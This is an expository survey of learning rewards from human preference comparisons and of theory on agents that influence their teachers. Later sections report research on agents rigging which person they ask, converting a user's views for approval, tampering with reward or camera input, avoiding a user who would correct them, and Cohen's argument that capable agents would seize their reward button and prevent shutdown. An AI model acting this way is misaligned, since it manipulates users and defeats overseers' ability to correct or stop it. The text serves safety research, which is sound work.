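A teacher who gives feedback by pressing buttons has to supply numbers, and the convergence proofs hold only if those numbers follow a formula. She can instead compare two clips of the robot at work and pick the better one, and software infers the numbers from many such choices. To do this, the software needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how her choices depend on what she wants.

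### From choices to rewards

Most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If two clips are worth R₁ and R₂ to the teacher, the model gives the probability that she prefers the first as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 4 gives 98 per cent. She therefore makes most of her mistakes on clips that are about equally good. Her consistency also sets the unit of reward, because a difference of 1 is one that she ranks correctly 73 per cent of the time.

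To fit a reward model, the software looks for the rewards that make her choices as probable as possible. Suppose the current rewards imply a 73 per cent chance that she picks the sink over the kitchen counter. Each time she picks the sink, the software widens the gap between the two rewards in proportion to 0.27, the probability it had given to the counter. Each time she picks the counter, it narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. These corrections balance if she picks the sink 73 times in 100.

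If she also prefers the counter to the coffee table 73 per cent of the time, the two gaps add up to 2, and the model predicts that she will prefer the sink to the table 88 per cent of the time. A designer can check this prediction against her choices. If she actually prefers the sink only 75 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model does not describe her preferences accurately. A small sample can also distort the fit. If she has picked the sink ten times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so designers limit the rewards.

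Scoring every possible clip separately would take far too many comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) therefore analyses rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For the cup robot, the features might be the number of cups in the sink, the noise and the time taken. A choice between two clips then changes the predicted rewards for every other clip with those features.

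### What unlimited comparisons determine

Even if the owner answered every possible comparison infinitely often, more than one reward function might fit her answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If she follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares fragments of any length, including a single step against no step, her answers determine the reward of every physically possible step.

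If she compares only complete runs, her comparisons don't fully determine the reward. For example, a reward model might wrongly add 0.9 when the robot picks up a cup, subtract 0.1 for each step it carries the cup, and subtract 1 when it puts the cup down. With γ = 0.9 and one step of carrying, these errors add up to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 1 = 0. They cancel however long the robot carries the cup, so no comparison of complete runs can reveal them. They are harmless because they don't change the best policy.

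A teacher who never makes mistakes reveals less about her goals than one who makes Bradley–Terry mistakes, which are more frequent when the options are closer in value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. Whether the prize is 9 or 11, a teacher who makes no mistakes prefers a clip of winning to a clip of playing safe, and playing safe to losing. Her choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another, so the agent cannot tell whether to gamble.

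A Bradley–Terry teacher reveals the distances by how often she makes mistakes. But she would prefer the safe clip to the winning one only about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 59,900 if it is 11, so measuring the distances this way would take more comparisons than any owner will sit through. Skalse and colleagues also note that many other kinds of human error would not carry this information. Asking her about the gamble itself is more practical, for example whether she would rather have one cup carried safely or four cups carried with a one-in-ten chance of a fall. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between such lotteries determine the distances up to a change of unit, apart from harmless ambiguities like the one above.

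Comparisons between clips of equal length leave a more dangerous gap, because they can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Suppose each step towards the sink or away from it has a reward of −1, so the robot should hurry. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises the totals of two four-step clips by 8 each, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The altered reward fits her choices just as well as the original, but it gives the robot +1 for every step, so the robot does best by never arriving. This is the positive circuit again, though here the teacher has not praised anything too much. Knox and colleagues report that the standard method did catastrophically badly on their grid-world tasks until they added a fix for this problem. Many designers avoid it by making all episodes equally long.

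### Separating goals from irrationality

These results assume that the designer knows how the teacher's goals produce her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

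Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Say the owner always carries her own cups to the sink. She may want them there and act sensibly, or she may want them on the floor and always do the opposite of what would serve her. She may want nothing and act from habit. Or she may value each movement for its own sake and never look ahead. All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which one is right.

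When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this doesn't help either. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is almost as short. They conjecture that the correct explanation is longer than the habit one because it has to describe her biases in detail, and support this with examples such as people whose willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers.

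In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player, Alice, holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be counting on her cards, or she may have concluded from Bob's confidence that his hand is even better and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call fits both explanations. We would normally decide between them by watching her play on other evenings, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would rely on many assumptions we already hold about people.

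Picking a clip is also behaviour, so the argument applies to comparisons too. If the owner picks the sink clip 73 per cent of the time, a reward gap of +1 fits if she tends to pick what she prefers, and a gap of −1 fits if she tends to pick the opposite. The Bradley–Terry model rules out the second case by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to such premises, which they call *normative assumptions*, and hope that a minimal set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. People often agree about what someone else is trying to do, which requires some shared assumptions.

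An owner probably doesn't systematically choose what she hates. The harder cases arise when she chooses sensibly, but by a different standard from the one the software uses to interpret her choices.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The standard method assumes that the person compares the rewards collected within each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, while in another clip a car avoids the crash with only a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward within its clip, yet most people would prefer its driving.

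They propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the clip's actions fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The stars mean that the robot acts optimally after the action. Each term is the negative of the advantage, measured against the best policy instead of the robot's current one. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the robot starts five steps from the sink. A clip of two steps towards the sink has a regret of 0. A clip of two steps away has a regret of 4, because the robot then needs seven more steps instead of three. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50–50 split. Using regret in the logistic formula instead gives a 98 per cent chance that the person prefers the first clip.

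Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based choices identifies the optimal policies. The proof assumes only that the person picks the clip with less regret more than half the time and is evenly split when the regret is equal. It doesn't require the logistic curve or any particular error rate. Her choices then rank all clips, and the highest-ranked have zero regret, which means every action in them is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for this kind of modest assumption, but it requires her to recognise the best action when she sees it. Knox and colleagues expect her to do this less reliably where she lacks expertise.

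In a test of how people choose, workers hired on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared clips from a delivery game. The agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to policies that better matched the game's true scoring. The game was deterministic and easy to understand, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks in which the teacher doesn't know the best move.

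*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people choose by regret but the software assumes they choose by summed reward. The two formulas have the same form, so the software learns the optimal advantage and treats it as reward. In the sink example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the sink, −1 for waiting and −2 for a step away. A robot that maximises it will walk straight to the sink, whether or not it looks ahead.

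However, comparisons between equal-length clips don't determine the constant, so a fit that adds 1.5 to the reward at every step matches them equally well. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever then earns 50, while walking to the sink earns about 7. A myopic robot still goes to the sink, because the constant raises the reward of all actions equally.

A reward function learned from choices based on regret can also fail when circumstances change. Suppose the robot carries a stack of cups and has a 90 per cent chance of arriving (worth +1 to the owner) and a 10 per cent chance of dropping them (worth −4). The expected reward is 0.5. A reward function that gives 0 for arriving and +5 for dropping the cups has the same expected reward. Regret depends only on expected values, so the owner's choices can't distinguish the two. If she then has the floor polished and the robot drops the stack half the time,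 the true expected reward falls to −1.5, but the false function gives +2.5. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: if the data depend only on Q-values, the learned reward can be almost anything where the effects of actions have changed. An owner who judged outcomes instead would have revealed her dislike of broken cups as soon as she saw a clip of the robot dropping them.

### What the teacher sees and believes

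A clip may show only part of what happened. Suppose a cup in the sink is worth +1 to the owner, a cup hidden behind the sofa is worth −1, and each step the robot takes subtracts 0.1. The sink is six steps away and the sofa two, so the true totals are 0.4 and −1.2. If the owner saw everything, she would prefer the sink clip 83 per cent of the time. But from her chair she can't tell a hidden cup from one in the sink, so she values the clips at 0.4 and 0.8 and prefers the sofa clip 60 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on her choices therefore learns to score hiding a cup above putting it in the sink.

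Telling the software that she can't see behind the sofa would stop it from drawing the wrong conclusion. But it still couldn't infer that she dislikes hidden cups, because that dislike doesn't affect her choices. Her choices can reveal it only if she gets up and looks, or if the designer shows her a different camera angle.

A teacher's beliefs about the agent also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. A teacher who judges by regret assumes the car will drive perfectly after the behaviour she is judging. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people instead imagine how this particular agent will drive, so the paper replaces the optimal advantage in the regret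 formula with the advantage under that imagined policy.

Single-step comparisons also limit the damage from a wrong belief. Suppose the person's estimate of one action's value in one state is off by δ, but she otherwise compares single steps without error. The robot may then choose that action, which is worse than the right one by at most δ each time. The discounted number of visits to the state is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the total loss is at most 1. If she overrates one action and underrates its rival by δ each, the loss per visit can be as large as 2δ.

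A mistake about the robot's skill doesn't cancel out, unlike the out-of-date owner's error in the COACH example. An owner who remembers the robot dropping cups in May may still prefer clips where it moves slowly and carefully in October, long after it has stopped dropping them.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated teachers on a 7-by-7 grid, which had a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. When the agent made no random moves, the average return was 7.92 with a teacher who knew this and 3.47 with a teacher who thought half its moves were random. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.36 with a teacher who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought none were. But when 10 per cent were random, the teacher who knew this produced a lower average return (1.47) than the one who thought none were (3.11).

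In a later experiment with people, one group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the rules, a second watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the car obey the rules (p = 0.015).

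The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only the answers participants gave with extreme confidence. A crash video may also make people more careful, regardless of what they believe about the car. Still, the clips were the same in every group, so something other than their content affected the choices. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling teachers about the agent's known limits and showing them its recent behaviour between rounds of comparisons.

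### How a good fit can produce a bad policy

Even with the right preference model, a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead the robot to choose a bad action. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four actions. In a household version, the robot can put a cup beside the owner's laptop or in the sink, and in either place it can turn the handle to the wall or not. To the owner, a cup beside the laptop is worth −1, a cup in the sink is worth 0, and turning the handle to the wall adds 0.1. The best action is therefore to put the cup in the sink with its handle to the wall.

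Suppose she makes 999 comparisons about the handles of cups beside the laptop and only one between the laptop and the sink. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she gets that one wrong 27 per cent of the time. If she does, the reward model ranks the laptop above the sink, and the robot puts every cup by the laptop, losing at least 1 unit of reward per cup. The model still predicts almost all the comparisons in its data about as well as anyone could. A million more questions about handles wouldn't correct the ranking, but ten more about the laptop and the sink probably would, because the majority of eleven answers is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time.

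The average error hides the problem because it weights each situation by how often it appears in the data, while the robot chooses its own situations. If the average error is 0.01 per clip, and one clip in 1,000 shows a cup beside the laptop, the error on those clips could be as large as 10. A robot that maximises the predicted reward will favour situations where the prediction is too high.

*Coverage* prevents this. If no situation is more than five times as common under the robot's new policy as in the clips she judged, the reward model's average error under that policy is at most five times its error on those clips, or 0.05 here. The same bound on frequency must hold for the best policy, since the robot can also go wrong by underrating it. The robot's loss is then at most the sum of the reward model's average errors under the two policies, or 0.1. But training keeps changing the policy,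 so clips that once covered it may no longer do so. Later experiments measure the resulting over-optimisation.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a *pessimistic* method that needs less coverage. It applies the worst-case rule of Cohen and Hutter's agent to all the weights reasonably consistent with the comparisons. With only a single answer in favour of the laptop, the laptop could still be much worse than the sink, so the robot uses the sink. As comparisons accumulate, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks towards zero, while the ordinary method's expected loss stays above 0.1.

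But the method measures each action against a reference, and it succeeds here only if that reference is the sink. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common option in the data, which in this example is the place beside the laptop. The sink would then be the uncertain alternative, and pessimism would keep every cup next to the laptop. Pessimism keeps the robot close to a familiar option, so it helps only if that option is good.

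### How many comparisons one person needs

For rewards with d feature weights, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), as long as the comparisons cover the relevant differences. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from constant factors. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. For a single gap with a true size of 1, standard statistics gives these figures:

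| Comparisons | 95% margin of error | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.44 | 17 minutes |
| 400 | ±0.22 | 1.1 hours |
| 1,600 | ±0.11 | 4.4 hours |
| 10,000 | ±0.04 | 28 hours |

Estimating ten unknown weights takes about ten times as many comparisons as estimating one with the same total error. For ten features, an owner would need 4,000 comparisons to reach the precision in the second row, which would take about 11 hours.

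She needs far fewer comparisons if the robot only has to identify the better of two options. When the gap between them is 1, eleven comparisons are enough to identify the better one 95 per cent of the time. A gap of 0.1 takes about 1,100 comparisons, but choosing the worse option then loses only 0.1. One person therefore has enough time to teach the robot her strong preferences on a modest number of points, and it makes little sense to spend that time on her weak ones.

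The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Zhu and colleagues note that their result suggests asking next about the pair whose difference the earlier comparisons cover least. In the laptop example, the software would soon have stopped asking about handles. Rankings also save effort, because an owner who puts four clips in order answers six pairwise questions at once, although the answers overlap. Zhu and colleagues show that software can learn from the whole ranking or from the six pairs, and that using the whole ranking is more accurate given enough data. They mention advice to keep such lists to seven items or fewer, because people can't hold many more in mind.

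These rates assume that the designer already knows the right features. Large neural networks learn their own features, and for such non-linear rewards Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. They left open whether a better analysis could remove it.

The rates also assume that all the answers come from one fixed set of preferences. At ten comparisons a day, the owner would need more than a year to make 4,000, and her preferences may change in that time.

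## Theory of agents that can influence their teacher

The robot works in the owner's home while she teaches it, and what it does there can change her preferences, or at least her answers. If its reward depends on those answers, it may get more reward by changing them than by doing what she wants.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who asks a parent which career to choose and treats the first answer as final. The child earns a reward of 10 by a banker's standards if the answer is "banker", and 1 by a doctor's standards if it is "doctor". A child that maximises reward under whichever goal it ends up with therefore does better if it hears "banker".

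Whether the child can arrange this depends on what the parents would say. If they always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends only on the world and the agent's actions only help it find out what the goal is.

Now suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and the child knows this. The child then picks its own goal by picking which parent to ask. The process is *riggable*, because the agent's actions change the goal it can expect to end up with.

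In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the child doesn't know which answer either will give. Whichever parent it asks, it has a 50 per cent chance of each career. This process is *unriggable* because no policy changes the expected goal. But the child still has influence, because its choice of parent decides its career if the parents disagree.

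Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, P(h | π) its probability under policy π, and R̄(h) the average reward function that the learning process assigns after h. The process is unriggable if the sum Σₕ P(h | π) R̄(h) is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. For the uncertain child, the sum is ½ banker + ½ doctor whichever parent it asks.

The problem with two parents can also arise with one teacher whose answers depend on her mood. Suppose the owner tells the robot to leave the cups alone if it asks when she has come home tired, but to clear them away if it asks at the weekend. If reward is easier to earn by leaving them, a robot that knows her habits does best by asking on a weekday evening, when she is likely to be tired.

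### What the definitions guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence about a fixed fact to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that assigns the same average goal after every history, so the two processes have the same best policy.

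The constructed goals can look odd. For the uncertain child, the goal is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor in the world where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of banker and doctor in the worlds where they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child could be in either kind of world, and the average of the two goals is a pure banker's goal.

Being unriggable is still a weak guarantee, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will play white while wanting black to win, or the reverse. With or without the swap, it has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with the goal "white wins", so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

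Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss on every possible goal in order to end up with an easier one. In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". If there is a fine of 1 for asking the mother, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career, giving 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

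Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. For every riggable process, some reassignment of goals to answers makes the best policy do it. A riggable process may behave well with one set of rewards, but only because those rewards don't expose the flaw.

### Refusing to ask

The same paper tests the example on a grid of 4 by 3 squares. The father stands one step from the agent and the mother two steps away in the other direction. A pile of money (for bankers) and a stethoscope (for doctors) are each one step from the start. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. Until the agent asks a parent, its goal is an equal mixture of both careers.

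Armstrong and colleagues trained this standard agent with Q-learning and compared it with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its reward, as it counts it | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
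| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows the mother's answer, but the answer affects its goal only once it has heard it, so it walks four extra steps to ask. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. As long as it doesn't ask, half of its goal is still to be a banker, and the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. An owner would see that the robot had stopped asking questions and might think it had learned what she wanted.

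The counterfactual agent is a way to repair any riggable process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a reward function written on a note in an envelope. An agent can't affect a note that someone wrote an hour ago, but if it maximises whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. The counterfactual agent instead maximises what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write its own note, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

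In the third row, the repair lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 because it has to walk further to reach the mother. The greater burden falls on the designer, who must choose the imagined default in advance and define terms such as "asking" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The repair also works badly when a person lives with the agent for a long time. Suppose the owner discovers, after months with the robot, that she hates its noise at breakfast. She would never have formed this wish without the robot, so a robot that serves the wishes she would have had without it can ignore her complaint.

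### Teachers whose wishes change

In the career example, the parents' answers are fixed and the child only chooses between them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the teacher's wishes change. Each action can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's state of mind, θ. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person can judge the same step differently in different states of mind, and the designer has to decide which judgement counts.

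Their example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now judges such a step at −100. But a single step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then judges every further step at +100. If the system stops, he reverts to his old self. Counting inaction as 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The gain from converting Bob is 0 for two steps, 100 for three and 800 for ten. In an endless task, the gain is positive if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A system that maximises the sum of the approval he gives at each moment will therefore convert him unless it is very short-sighted. It doesn't need to deceive him about its performance, because his later approval is sincere.

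Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions, where one action permanently changes the person. If the highest average approval the agent can get after the change is greater than the highest it can get without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the planning horizon is long enough. The objective then has an *influence incentive*, meaning that all its optimal policies change how the person's wishes develop, compared with the agent doing nothing.

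The system could instead keep using the reward function Bob had at the start. This protects him if he had not yet been converted. But if the designer recorded his wishes after a conversion, the system will keep him converted, and will convert him again if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob again later may not help, because a converted Bob will ask the system to continue.

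An agent that follows a person's initial wishes can also act against what that person later wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His assistant motivates him to become one. He then hates the life and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original judgement counts.

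The numbers alone can't show which version to trust. Suppose a piano pupil hates the first lesson and loves playing ever after. The rewards could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet most people would want the teacher to persist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none of them gets every case right:

| What the system maximises | What it does to the unconverted Bob | Main weakness |
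|---|---|---|
| Approval at each moment | Converts him, given three steps or more | Rewards changing the person |
| Approval of the final Bob, looking back | Converts him, even with one step | Ignores all his earlier selves |
| Approval of the initial Bob | Leaves him alone | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
| Approval of Bob as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop further, and can still influence him |
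| Approval at each moment, without altering how he develops | Leaves him alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Approval of the next step only | Leaves him alone | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Approval of one version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Someone has to select it |
| The best policies among those that every version rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | May allow only inaction |

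The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence if every version of the person welcomes it, but in Bob's case only inaction passes this test. Their analysis already assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible wishes and how its actions would change them, so collecting more feedback would not remove the difficulty.

A shorter planning horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. It rules out plans that take many steps, and it can remove the incentive for a conversion like Bob's. TAMER, which optimises only for the next reaction, would never take the initial loss of 100. But a short horizon also makes an agent ignore later harm. A news feed that maximises the next click always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the loss of trust among disappointed readers. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored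 longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Tampering with the feedback

An agent can also interfere with feedback before it reaches the learning algorithm, without changing what the teacher wants. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to identify which designs give the agent an incentive to do this. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to tamper with the feedback if no such path passes through it, and may have one otherwise.

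They illustrate the designs in a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the mistake. Two squares let the agent change its reward for rocks and for diamonds, between −1 and +1.

An ordinary agent that maximises all its future reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is for the agent to judge the future by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by making that function more generous. But this agent may foresee that a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks, and so avoid the user and keep collecting them. If it instead plans as though its current function will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid her or to touch the squares. The user corrects the function when the agent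 passes her, and the agent then gathers diamonds.

This result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions and that it score states of the world, not itself. An agent that doesn't protect its reward function from the user also leaves it exposed to accidents. And the agent can still tamper with the reward function's input, for example by sticking pictures of diamonds on its own camera. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of the current image. This works only if the designer can read those beliefs correctly.

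Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that capable agents would tamper with their rewards unless designers prevent it. Suppose an owner rewards a robot by pressing a green button, and every press so far has followed a tidy room. Everything the robot has seen fits two explanations, that the reward comes from the owner's satisfaction or that it comes from the movement of the button. The robot can test them by pressing the button itself while cups lie on the floor. The reward still arrives, which refutes the first explanation. No observation can refute the second, because every reward the robot ever receives comes through the button.

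In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen divides the argument into six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information that is worth having.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
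4. Testing the explanations costs little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including the people who would try to stop it.

The argument includes the last two premises because people would soon switch off a robot they caught pressing its own button. To keep receiving reward, the robot must also prevent them from switching it off.

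The middle premises depend on one another, as an example shows. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per step, control of the button would yield 1, and the robot loses 1 unit of reward by running the test. If the robot gives the button explanation a probability of 1 per cent, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step, which makes up for the lost reward after 1,000 steps. With a probability of one in a billion, this takes ten billion steps.

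Cohen accepts that the argument fails for some agents. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that can be tampered with, so the third premise is false. A myopic agent doesn't look far enough ahead for the test to be worthwhile. A designer could also try to teach the agent the difference between its intended reward and what the camera shows, by covering the camera, showing a false reward and marking it as one that doesn't count. But the agent can then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera shows, except when someone has marked it as not counting. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the unwanted explanation implausible, and would like to see people try.

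Some researchers object that a trained agent doesn't pursue reward. Training keeps the policies that scored well, but those policies need not represent the score, just as a dog bred for performance need not know that anyone was judging it. Cohen replies that an agent that has to succeed at unfamiliar tasks must work out from its observations what counts as success, and it can interfere with those observations. This is a good argument that such an agent needs evidence about its goal, but a less convincing one that it will pursue the evidence instead of the goal. That depends on which explanation training favours, which only experiments with trained agents can settle.

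### Assistance games and the off switch

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier results on agents that resist shutdown. It gives an ordinary reward maximiser two extra actions. One shuts the agent down, with a reward of 0 forever. The other, tampering, fixes all later rewards at more than twice the normal maximum. Suppose normal rewards are at most 1, the fixed reward is 2.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Normal actions then return at most 10 in total, and shutdown returns 0. Tampering returns 0.9 × 2.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.9, even if the first step earns nothing.

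The main proposed solution changes what the agent maximises. In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it, and the agent learns about it from what she does. Her button presses are now evidence about the reward instead of the reward itself, so the robot gains nothing by pressing the button. Everitt and colleagues show that, under conditions similar to those above, the only motive such an agent can have for influencing her feedback is to make it more informative. This is mostly welcome, though they note that it could lead the agent to interrogate her forcefully.

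Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when such an agent leaves a decision to the person. Suppose the robot is considering throwing out a chipped mug. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the owner would be glad (+1) and a 20 per cent chance that the mug is a keepsake (−3). It has three options:

- Throwing the mug out at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average.
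- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Announcing the plan and waiting is worth 0.8, if she allows it when it is good for her and switches the robot off when it isn't.

In general, the action has some unknown value U to her. If she judges correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting at once always yields U and switching off always yields 0, so waiting is never worse than either. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot accepts the off switch because, if she used it, the robot would learn that its plan was bad.

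People make mistakes, however. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − e) − 0.6e = 0.8 − 1.4e. This is more than 0.2 as long as e is below 43 per cent. But the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the mug is a keepsake | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
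|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 2.9% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of her response) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when it is slightly better for her. If she presses the switch at random, the slope is 0 and only the loss remains, so the robot has an incentive to do without a switch. In the paper's example of when this is right, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

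The robot becomes less willing to wait as it learns. This is harmless if its growing confidence is justified. A designer could keep the robot uncertain on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also assume that the robot can learn only from the owner's decision. If it could learn about the mug another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

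*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) applies the reasoning to any decision that an agent could hand over to a person. Whether the agent should defer depends on how confident it is in its own choice and in the person's. If it misjudges either, the argument for deference can fail.

### When the agent's model of the teacher is wrong

An agent in an assistance game never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how the owner's behaviour relates to that reward. The designer has to specify this relationship, as with any attempt to infer a person's goals from her choices.

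*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers its owner's wishes from her orders and then does what seems best for her. The paper proves that with a correct model the inferring robot does at least as well on average, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. In the long run, it obeys only when her order is the best one, and its advantage comes from disobeying the other orders.

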